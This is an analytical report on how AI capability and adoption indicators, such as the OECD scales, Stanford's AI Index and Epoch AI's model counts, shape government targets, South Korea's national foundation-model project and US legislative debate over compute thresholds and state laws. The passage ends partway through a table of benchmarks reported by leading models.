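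The OECD team that built the indicators thought benchmark results meant little to people outside the field. A legislator who learns that a model scored 74% on a test still doesn't know what the model can do in an office or a school. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that human abilities are a better yardstick because they stay relatively fixed, whereas new models quickly outgrow a benchmark.

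Experts order each scale's five levels by difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers solved problems, such as finding information the way Google Search does. Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts rate current AI using whatever evidence exists, which may include formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems. They judge how relevant each piece is, and rely on their own judgement where there is no evidence. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs reliably.

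The rating reflects only what the best systems do reliably, so if they solve some level 4 problems but often fail at level 3, it stays at 2. This helps keep impressive demonstrations from misleading policymakers, but it can also hide that a system is already useful, or dangerous, in the cases where it succeeds. The rating describes the state of the art as a whole, so any particular product may lack some of the abilities at that level.

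The OECD rated AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. The experts settled those ratings in November 2024, about seven months before publication, so they are now two years old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but Karamanli still described the indicators as a beta version in September 2026. A five-level scale should go out of date more slowly than a benchmark score, since small improvements do not change the level, but two years is a long time for a guide to what AI can do now.

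The OECD says the indicators let policymakers check the claims of technology leaders independently. This is most convincing for the middle levels, which often have standard tests. The claims that most need checking are about AI that matches people at everything, which would mean level 5 on all nine scales. At the higher levels, the OECD often has only its experts' estimates. Estimates from experts who do not work for the company making the claim are still valuable, but they are harder to interpret because some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, as the team acknowledges. The OECD plans a monthly survey of experts and, from 2027, work on new tests for the levels that lack them.

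None of the nine scales measures safety. The OECD suggests that the levels can help show when an ability raises safety concerns, for example when a system could act on its own in warfare or health care. But a model with strong safeguards would support the same rating as a model with none.

### Three official numbers

Governments have more reason to act on a number once it is in a law or a national plan. The European Union, China and the United States all have official numbers about the spread of AI, but attach very different consequences to them.

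| | Number | Who reports it | What follows a miss | Safety measure beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Decade | 75% of businesses using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030 | European Commission, every year | Recommendations to the country | None |
| China, AI Plus | More than 70% "penetration" of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 | The state planning agency coordinates the work | No penalty in the plan | Instructions on safety, but no number |
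| US, federal inventory | More than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 | Each federal agency, every year | There is no target to miss | A label for risky uses, with required safeguards |

The EU's target is part of the Digital Decade programme, which became law in December 2022. The Commission reports on progress each year, using surveys by national statistical offices. A business counts if it uses any one of the three technologies. In 2023, 45% of EU businesses bought cloud services and 8% used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. If enough businesses rented online storage, a country could reach 75% with hardly any of them using AI.

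AI use has since grown to 13.5% of businesses in 2024 and 20% in 2025. These surveys leave out most businesses with fewer than ten employees, so the 20% is not directly comparable with the American figure of about a quarter, which includes very small firms.

If a country falls behind, the Commission can recommend measures, and the government is expected to take them into account in its national plan or explain why it will not, but it does not pay a fine. The programme's other targets cover areas such as digital skills, fast internet, computer chips and online public services, and none of them measures harm from AI. The EU regulates that separately through the AI Act, so a government could neglect to enforce the Act and still report excellent progress towards the 75% target.

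China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025 with a target of 70% "penetration". The plan does not define the term, which could mean the share of people, companies or devices, so officials have a lot of room to decide whether they have met the target. The plan sets no penalty for missing it, but China's central government often judges local officials by how well they meet its goals, so even a vague target can put pressure on a province. A local government that needs to show progress could hand out subsidised AI devices that few people go on to use. The penetration figure would then soon stop being a good measure of AI use, an example of Goodhart's law.

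The plan asks officials to strengthen safety and mentions risks such as opaque models, false answers and discrimination, but it sets no numerical target for any of them. A provincial official can therefore report, for example, that penetration rose from 50% to 60%, but can only describe what the province did about safety.

The American inventory counts the federal government's uses of AI but sets no target for them. A presidential order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses, apart from those in areas such as national security, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 uses when first published, about twice as many as the year before. Agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

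An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment, monitoring and human oversight, to uses labeled "high-impact". Agencies had a year to comply and must stop any use that does not, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The inventory thus links a measure of AI's spread to a rule about its risks, unlike the European and Chinese targets.

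The list still records only procedures. It can show that an agency tested a system that decides on disability benefits, but not how many people the system wrongly refused. Agencies also decide which of their own uses are high-impact, and each use they label this way brings them extra work. If the number of such uses fell next year, agencies might have become more careful with AI or might be applying the label more sparingly.

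## What does a government do when it dislikes its score?

American agencies decide which of their own AI uses to label high-impact, but no government can set its own figures in Stanford's AI Index. A government that dislikes its figures can ask Stanford to check the data or try to produce more of what Stanford counts. South Korea has done both since April 2024, when the report listed no South Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT.

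### The zero of 2024

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed no foundation models and no notable models from South Korea. According to The Asia Business Daily (2024), it listed 109 foundation models from the United States, 20 from China, 8 from the United Kingdom and 4 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as two notable models from Egypt. The report also ranked South Korea first in the world for AI patents per person.

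South Korea did have foundation models. Lee (2024), in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director*, reports that the science ministry disputed the finding and named three: HyperCLOVA X from the internet company Naver, Exaone 2.0 from LG and Gauss from Samsung. Ha Jung-woo, who led AI development at Naver, objected that HyperCLOVA had nearly 100 citations and dozens of related papers. He also thought the count of only 20 models for China showed how much the list had missed. Stanford had cautioned that Korean and Chinese models might be missing, but this had little effect on the headlines.

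Ha had a commercial interest in the subject. In the same post he asked the government for much stronger support for the industry, and a few months later he told the regulatory news service MLex that Naver was promoting "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country itself controls, as a business model. This shows how a company can use a bad national score to argue for public money, though it doesn't make his objection wrong.

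Some Korean researchers thought the complaints addressed the wrong problem. Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist at KAIST, argued that the country should publicise its own work instead of correcting foreign reports (Kim, in *Where is our AI command center?*). *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (2024), a commentary from the Korean researchers' website Dr. Kim's Network, was harsher, arguing that Korean companies had largely failed to make a global impact. Both arguments could be right even if Stanford's count was inaccurate.

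The next edition listed one notable Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) called this a partial redemption after a "humiliating" zero.

| Edition of the AI Index | Notable models, South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 61 | 15 |
| 2025 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026, first version | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026, revised version | 8 | 59 | 35 |

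### A state project for Korean models

In June 2025 the government launched a project to build Korean foundation models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's best (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the ministry gives competing teams computing power and helps pay for their data, then evaluates them every six months until 2027 and drops the weaker ones. The project's stated purpose is to end dependence on foreign models, which the ministry regards as a risk to the country's technology, culture and economic security.

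LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the first five teams. They presented their models at the end of December 2025, in time to count towards that year's total.

The ministry scored the models in January 2026. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, benchmarks counted for 40 points, the judgement of ten outside experts for 35 and the experience of 49 professional users for 25. Ten of the 40 benchmark points came from a government agency's tests, which covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. Reliability and safety therefore made up less than a tenth of the total score.

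| Team | Model | Result in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | Passed, with the top score of 90.2 out of 100 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | Passed |
| Upstage | Solar Open 100B | Passed |
| NC AI | VARCO | Dropped for missing a benchmark threshold |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B | Dropped for lack of originality |

The project's rules require a team to train its model from scratch. Naver Cloud had used open-source video and audio components without retraining them from scratch, and the ministry ruled that its model was not independent enough.

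### From five models to eight

The 2026 edition came out on 13 April and included five Korean models, and the ministry quickly publicised the country's third place. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said national support, including for "securing proprietary AI models", was showing results (DigitalToday (2026)). He also repeated the government's goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

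Ten days later the ministry announced that Stanford would raise the count to eight, because the report had omitted some models and the ministry had asked for a further check. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists four from LG and one each from Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and Naver Cloud. The eight include all five models from the state project.

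The current version of the report lists eight models for South Korea. LG has four in the charts both before and after the revision, so the three additions came from the other companies. The only models those companies have on the list are the ones they built for the project.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. The project's models appeared in the last days of December, and Epoch AI can be slow to add less prominent models, which may be why three were missing from the copy of its list that Stanford HAI took in February. Stanford took its second copy the day before the ministry's announcement. It reran the whole count, which raised the American and Chinese totals too, so it did not make an exception for one country.

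However, neither the revised report nor Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter mentions a correction or the Korean request. A footnote says only that Epoch AI keeps adding new and old models, so the totals may differ from those in the previous year's report. The text also states that the list is "not a census". A reader who sees both five and eight cited as the number of Korean models would not learn from the report why the figures differ.

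South Korea came third with either number, since no other country besides the United States and China had more than one model. It would probably have come third without the project too. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had listed three LG models, months before the project's teams presented anything. The minister's claim that state support had produced the ranking was therefore weak, at least for this project.

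### What the model count leaves out

The ministry said the correction showed that the world was recognising the performance of Korean models. But the ministry had rejected two of the eight in January, one of them for poor benchmark results. Epoch AI could still list them because it includes any model that meets at least one of several criteria, such as a high enough training cost. A government that pays for computing power can therefore help a model qualify even if the model performs poorly. The Korean models may have qualified in other ways, but the count doesn't show which criteria they met.

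On 11 August 2026, in the second round, the ministry again announced that Epoch AI had listed the new models of all the remaining teams, now four including the start-up Motif Technologies. Shin & Kim called the list one of the leading measures of national AI competitiveness. The list counts each of the four as one notable model, but two days later Artificial Analysis, a company that combines nine benchmarks into a single score, published different scores for them. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, while the best American model scored 63.

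The ministry's evaluation was much more informative, but it also mostly measured capability. Artificial Analysis's score made up 25 of the 100 points in this round. Seo's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026) lists the nine benchmarks behind it, which cover work such as coding, banking tasks and scientific reasoning. One tests whether a model gives false answers, but none is specifically about safety. The government agency's tests made up another 15 points. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG also earned credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, so safety affected the evaluation to some degree, though it doesn't affect the model count.

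The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the benchmarks, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (An (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The ministry then dropped Motif, which had the best benchmark score, because its model did worse on usability. Motif asked for the detailed scores and filed an objection (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

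A better measure also supports South Korea's third place. Artificial Analysis put the country a clear third in model performance, behind the United States and China, according to the Edaily journalist Kim Hyun-ah (2026).

### Did the index cause the project?

The timing makes it possible, since the zero came fourteen months before the project. Korean officials also knew the figures well. Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute used Epoch AI's database to count large models by country (Bong, in *The Global Large-Scale AI Model Analysis 2024*) and published a briefing on the 2025 AI Index and its implications. There was also a personal connection, Ha Jung-woo, who joined the president's office as senior secretary for AI in June 2025, the month the project began.

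Proof that the index prompted the spending would be a budget request or parliamentary record from before the launch that gave the index as a reason. Officials' public reasons are different. The summary of South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 cites the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 as background and calls AI the key to renewed economic growth. Ha, who now holds a minister-level post on AI strategy, argues for Korean models because the United States could cut off access to American ones. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) quotes him on an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026. That control came too late to explain the launch, but the fear of dependence was already part of the project's official purpose.

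The project had many other causes and could easily have happened even if Stanford had counted three Korean models in 2024. ChatGPT had started a worldwide spending race. In September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol launched an AI committee that already aimed to make the country one of the top three (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024)). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which encouraged other countries to think they could catch up. Then Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election of June 2025 after promising heavy investment in AI.

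The Korean project's design also doesn't look like an attempt to raise the model count. India's reforms matched the World Bank's *Doing Business* indicators almost line by line, but the Korean project gives no points for a place on Epoch AI's list. It demands more originality than Epoch AI does, and every round reduces the number of teams that will release models. A ministry that only wanted a higher count would have kept all five teams and funded more. South Korea had reached third place in notable models by April 2026, but Bae still spoke of becoming a "true" top-three power, so the government evidently wanted more than a higher count.

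The benchmark gap with the best American model has had a clearer effect. The government's target was 95% of that model's score, which in August meant about 60 points, but Motif scored 47, or 75%. When the ministry announced the second-round results, it said it was considering a major restructuring because the gap with the leading models was so wide. In October it announced a separate project to compete with the best Chinese open models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, mostly for 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The older project will continue with a focus on industry. The government changed its plans even though its record on Epoch AI's list was perfect. The benchmark gap was not the only reason, since the vice minister also said that leading countries increasingly treat AI models as national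 security assets.

The index probably played a modest role. The zero embarrassed people in government and industry, and it gave companies like Naver a good argument for support they already wanted.

### A corrected record or a managed score

The ministry had a strong factual case. The missing models had public names, and anyone could check whether they met Epoch AI's rules. Stanford had admitted in 2024 that its data might miss Korean work. Officials who notice that a widely quoted report is wrong about their country should tell the publisher, and the ministry did so openly. By contrast, China pressed the World Bank privately over *Doing Business*, and this led to changes in scores that depended on judgement.

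In some respects, the ministry also seems to have been managing its score. It asked Stanford to check the models that made its project look good, then presented their inclusion as proof of quality, although its own judges had rejected two of them. Within a day of the ranking's release, the minister used it to praise the government's policies. This is a reason to distrust the ministry's interpretation of the figure of eight, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

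The larger risk is that complaints will skew the index. Epoch AI's staff cannot find every model in the world, so a country whose ministry reads the list closely and complains may get a more complete count than one whose ministry doesn't. If a model from Brazil or Vietnam is missing, nobody may report it. The 2026 revision seems to have avoided the worst of this, because it added models from several countries. With each revision, Stanford HAI could publish a note naming the models it added and anyone who asked for the change, which would make such cases much easier to judge.

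## Which AI numbers do legislators use?

Legislators usually get AI numbers from arguments made by witnesses, companies, campaigners or their own research staff, and they can choose the ones that suit them. They seldom have as much at stake in one figure as a science ministry does. A zero in the AI Index can embarrass a ministry because it reflects on the ministry's own work.

### Numbers in papers for Congress

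The examples below come from a handful of keyword searches of American hearing papers, committee documents and research reports, most of them from 2025 and 2026. They can show how people in and around Congress use AI figures, but not how often, and kinds of numbers missing here may be common elsewhere in the record. One search for bills that quote an AI indicator report in their findings, the clauses where Congress gives its reasons for a law, found none, but it may have missed some.

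The searches did not cover the British or European Parliaments. Karamanli's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe relied on OECD material, but the report was about the OECD's work on AI, so it is poor evidence of what European legislators quote in ordinary debates.

Two of the American papers cite the AI Index, but they use it as a respectable reference and take no figures from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the 2025 edition's judgement that "China is closing the performance gap". *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, given to a House subcommittee in September 2025, cites the same edition twice, once for the claim that governments are spending billions on their own AI infrastructure and once for the claim that some governments and businesses rely on more autonomous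 models for important decisions. A good newspaper article could have supported either claim, and Turner Lee, of the Brookings Institution think tank, cites The Economist alongside the AI Index for the first.

The figures in the testimony came from elsewhere. Turner Lee cited McKinsey's finding that 92% of companies plan to invest more in AI. In April 2026 another witness, Kyle Chan, told the House committee on competition with China that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Microsoft's spending that year was between four and five times Alibaba's planned average of roughly $18 billion a year. The AI Index's figures for private investment show a 23-fold American lead. Chan compared two large companies' spending on equipment and other AI projects, which the AI Index mostly leaves out, so the two comparisons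 would give a legislator very different ideas of China's disadvantage.

| Kind of number | Example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Alibaba's and Microsoft's spending, April 2026 | The companies |
| US-China gap | "Closing", with no figure, June 2025 | AI Index |
| Business adoption | 92% of companies plan to invest more, September 2025 | McKinsey |
| Model counts | 32 from industry and three from academia, August 2023 | AI Index, in a campaign article |
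| State lawmaking | More than 1,000 bills in four months, May 2025 | Probably a count by state legislatures' own association |
| Jobs | None in these papers | – |
| AI incidents | None in these papers | – |

Some legislators appear to want better figures on jobs and adoption. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June, has sections in its table of contents on AI questions in federal surveys, voluntary company reporting on AI use, and detailed employment forecasts for the occupations most exposed to AI. If Congress passed these sections, members could quote official statistics instead of a consultancy's survey.

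The closest thing to a safety measure in any of these papers concerns a single child welfare tool. Turner Lee told the subcommittee that the tool disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations and that social workers rejected its risk ratings a third of the time, a figure from a news report. This evidence is arguably more useful to a legislator than a national ranking because it identifies a system, a harm and an agency that could address it.

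### The case for a national research resource

Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, made the clearest use of an AI Index figure in a campaign for a law. It wants Congress to establish a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics, non-profit researchers and start-ups computing power and data that they cannot afford themselves. In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would do this. Ten days later, in Stanford HAI's *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023), the institute's policy director, Russell Wald, cited that year's AI Index to say that industry had produced 32 AI "breakthroughs" in 2022, academia three and government none.

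The AI Index had counted significant machine-learning models, so a university that published a new theory or a better way to test models for danger would not have added to the total, however important the work was.

Wald argues, roughly, that industry builds nearly all the leading models because only the richest companies can pay for the computing and data, and that these companies want profit, so they neglect research that would mainly benefit the public. Wald therefore wants the government to give other researchers the means to do it. John Etchemendy, then co-director of Stanford HAI, added in an article from the institute that leaving the frontier to industry risks a "brain drain" from universities. The model count supports only the claim that industry builds nearly all the leading models. It does not show whether companies neglect valuable research, which is the claim a sceptic would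 dispute.

The count also tends to make universities look weaker in the latest year than they will look later. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, repeats the data's original caveat that a zero for academia means only that Epoch AI has not identified a notable academic model, and that academic papers can take years to gain recognition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for policymakers, opens with industry's share of notable models, which rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024. Some of that rise may be real, but some probably reflects academic models from 2024 that Epoch AI had not yet added. Industry's lead is too large for late additions to reverse.

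For the campaign's purposes, public spending might be a better number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the federal government put about $5.9 billion into AI contracts, grants and similar agreements in 2024. The chapter's highlights compare twelve years of this spending, about $20.4 billion, with $285.9 billion of American private investment in 2025 alone. Because the periods differ, the comparison understates the yearly difference.

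Passing the Act might not change the model count much, because a shared facility would mostly help many researchers with modest projects, few of which would meet Epoch AI's rules. Universities can do valuable work without competing with OpenAI, so the count is a poor target for the Act, even though it is used to promote the policy.

Wald writes that Stanford HAI's co-directors thought of a national research cloud in 2019 and won the support of the presidents and provosts of 22 of the top 30 computer science universities. A January 2021 defence law ordered a task force to plan it. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the institute's deputy director, Michael Sellitto, said that it could "take some credit for the idea". So the institute had been promoting the policy for about four years when it used the 2022 count to support it. There is no sign that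 the institute adjusted the count, which depends on Epoch AI's list. But the institute was campaigning for the bill, which gave it a reason to put helpful statistics first, and its summary for policymakers did so.

Legislators have given simpler reasons. Cory Booker, a sponsor of the Senate bill, cited the "steep financial costs" of AI research, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. The House Science Committee, which approved the House bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, described the aim as broadening access to computing power and data. Neither reason depends on a model count. The figure may still have helped earlier, by making a university complaint look like a measured national problem, but there is no direct evidence of this.

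The CREATE AI Act, which would write the National AI Research Resource into law, has wide support but has not passed. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version of the resource in 2024 (ASME, *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*), and that November 78 leaders from universities, industry and elsewhere urged Congress to pass the Act (Lynch and Wald, *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?*). The House bill then waited 15 months for a committee vote, judging by the dates in LegiScan's *US HB2385*. In June 2026 some House members put the resource into a broader draft that would also block state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Almost nobody opposes the resource, but its approval may now depend on this draft, which many people oppose.

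### The gap with China

Members of Congress cite competition with China to argue for less regulation in the dispute over state laws, but mostly for more regulation in the dispute over chip exports.

#### State AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation argue that it would slow American companies just as China is catching up. The Congressional Research Service quotes the AI Index when describing this argument. The AI Index has evidence on whether China is catching up, though the size of the gap depends heavily on which test is used. It has no evidence on the disputed point, which is whether state laws slow companies down.

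One number legislators use is a count of AI bills. In May 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose witness testified, the committee's memo described a growing patchwork of state laws and noted over 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of the year. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar total from the National Conference of State Legislatures and explains that it covers any bill containing the term AI, including resolutions that commemorate or commend something. The total also includes bills that never become law.

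Turner Lee used a smaller figure from the same association, which counted more than 100 measures enacted by 38 states by July 2025. Turner Lee took this as evidence that states were protecting their residents while Congress did little, and as a reason not to pause state lawmaking. Both sides therefore used the same organisation's data, but the count of proposals made the states look chaotic while the count of enacted measures made them look diligent. To know its legal burden, a company would need to count only the laws that impose duties on it, and that number would differ from company to company.

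Congress has not settled whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Both efforts to limit state regulation came after the AI Index's 2025 edition, but the White House had made American dominance in AI its official policy in January 2025, three months before that edition appeared. The report therefore could not have been the source of this view, though it could have been quoted in support of it.

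#### Chip exports

In the debate on chips, legislators often say there is a race with China without citing any indicator. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) describes a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 at which the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected to the flow of American chips to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee that heard Chan, based his argument on China's dependence on American technology, which he said it would "buy" or "steal", as Lucy Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post.

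A narrow performance gap can support either side of the argument over export controls. A senator can cite it to call for tighter controls, while a chipmaker can cite it as evidence that controls have failed and only cost American companies sales. They disagree about what the gap would be without controls, which a ranking of models cannot show. Chan's testimony was more useful here because it dealt with causes. Chan attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital, and warned that the United States would hold a decisive advantage only if computing power were all that mattered.

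*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the latest push for stricter controls to news reports that American officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties then pressed for investigations and for tighter rules in the annual defence bill. The most specific figure came from licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Legislators can act more easily on a record of their own government's decisions than on an estimate of national strength.

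Voters also pressure Congress for reasons that have little to do with indicators. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before the elections concerned the effect of data centres on household electricity costs, which people learn about from their bills.

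None of this evidence isolates the effect of an indicator report on legislators. Researchers could do so by sending a briefing on the AI Index to a random half of congressional offices, then comparing the two groups' later questions, bills and votes. An effect on questions would be much easier to detect than an effect on votes, because party, donors and local industry influence votes so strongly.

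### How the AI Index measures legislative attention

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition also contain five main counts of legislators' activity, most of them based on searches for a phrase.

| Count | Latest figure | What adds one to it |
|---|---|---|
| National laws | 25 in the United States, 2016–2025 | An AI-related law that a G20 country enacts |
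| Mentions in parliaments | 1,889 in 2024, across 75 countries and territories | A session whose record contains "artificial intelligence" |
| Hearings in Congress | 102 witnesses in 2025 | A witness at an AI-related hearing |
| State laws | 150 in 2025 | A law whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| Federal regulations | 58 in 2025 | An AI-related rule or executive order |

These counts are easy to repeat, and anyone can check them. They are also good evidence that legislatures talk about AI more than they used to, since the parliamentary figure is more than nine times that of 2016. But a session counts once whether its members debated AI all day or one of them mentioned it in passing. Mentions are also an unreliable sign of lawmaking, since Belgium, Portugal and Russia had passed many AI-related laws with relatively few mentions.

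#### Weak laws and strong ones

Stanford HAI counts laws by keyword, so some of the laws it counts are barely about AI. Its examples for 2024 include a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on the state's computer systems, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI, and a New York law that makes social media companies publish their terms of service. The count also misses any law that regulates "automated decisions" or "synthetic media" without using the keyword. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its state count is probably incomplete.

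Counting laws also obscures how much each one covers. A defence law with twenty AI provisions adds one to the national total, the same as a law that only sets up a committee. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 federal AI laws up to May 2025, and nearly half of them were provisions inside spending or defence acts. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the service calls arguably the most expansive of these laws, was part of a defence act.

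The most serious gap in counts of state AI laws is that they don't show whether a law strengthens or limits regulation. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI. Texas passed an AI law after legislators removed most of the obligations on private companies. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was one of the strictest, but in 2025 the legislature postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026. Each of these laws adds one to its state's total. A governor could cite a rising count as proof of tough regulation even if the new laws made regulation harder.

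The federal count has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists 59 regulations in 2024 and 58 in 2025, which looks steady. But the 2025 examples include an order replacing President Biden's safety framework with a policy of removing barriers to AI, another attacking state laws, and an export rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May. Stanford HAI describes this change of direction in the text, though someone who quotes only the chart would miss it.

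Stanford HAI's headline is that the number of hearing witnesses has grown twentyfold since 2017, from 5 to 102, but it has fallen by about a fifth since 2023, when it was 131. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but the "other" category, which includes non-profit organisations, has 38%. The rise still matters because companies now supply more witnesses than universities (15%) and government (10%) combined. Witness lists might be a better guide than counts of laws to whose numbers legislators hear.

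#### When the totals go down

The national totals can't be compared between editions because Stanford HAI changed its method and data source for 2026. Several totals fell even though they are cumulative.

| Country | 2025 edition, laws of 2016–2024 | 2026 edition, laws of 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
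| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Russia fell from joint second place in Stanford HAI's count of laws to having very few, although it had repealed none. Stanford HAI describes its new method in a footnote and warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

Improving on a keyword count requires reading the legislation. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, sorts federal bills into five categories by intent in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* and records how each would work and who would enforce it. This takes more labour and judgement, and a group with different politics might classify the same bill differently. But readers can see the classification and dispute it, which they can't do with a total of 150 laws.

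### Numbers written into law

Some laws use numerical thresholds to determine which companies they cover, so these numbers affect behaviour even if no legislator quotes them. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

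Training compute is simple to estimate in principle:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × training time in seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run achieves 35% of full speed. The total is about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the European threshold and about half the Californian one. With 40,000 chips, the model would exceed both thresholds.

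Before California used the figure of 10²⁶, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above it. The Congressional Research Service cites a July 2023 policy paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which had already described 10²⁶ as more computation than any model had taken to train. Other researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 was just under it. That suggests the order was aimed at the next generation of models, whereas the European threshold, ten times lower, covered GPT-4 from the start. California's legislature used 10²⁶ in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53. The figure therefore most likely passed from policy research to the executive order and then to state law, without coming from an indicator report.

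New York probably took its $500 million revenue threshold from California. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 relied on how much a developer spent on training, and New York added the revenue threshold after California had adopted it. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, so nobody needs an AI index to set or check such a threshold. It is less clear why both states chose $500 million rather than, say, $200 million.

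Indicator data matter more once a rule sets a threshold. The Congressional Research Service used Epoch AI's data to find out how many models the European rule would cover, and reported that numerous models had passed 10²⁵ operations by May 2025. As chips improve, a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models can cover ordinary ones, so legislators need someone to keep counting the models above it. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new act of parliament.

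Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model might be able to do, and revenue as a proxy for a company's ability to bear the cost of the rules. Training compute misses improvements that come from better methods and from giving a trained model more time to work on each answer. In the 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned against copying banking's practice of setting the strictest rules for the biggest firms, because small AI companies can affect the whole system too. An investor-funded start-up earning $50 million a year could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties, however dangerous the model was.

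## Which measures of AI safety are missing, and why?

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger because there is no agreed direct measure of danger. Such a measure could appear in the AI Index chapter *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which covers fourteen subjects, including privacy, environmental sustainability and safety. The chapter has some useful safety figures but leaves out most of those that would show how AI systems behave when they act on their own.

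### What the responsible AI chapter reports

The chapter's clearest evidence is a pair of tables about seven leading models. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results the developers had published for each model. It looked for nine tests of capability, such as SWE-bench Verified for fixing software bugs, and nine tests of responsible AI, such as BBQ for social bias and StrongREJECT for security. Counting the ticks gives this result:

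| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
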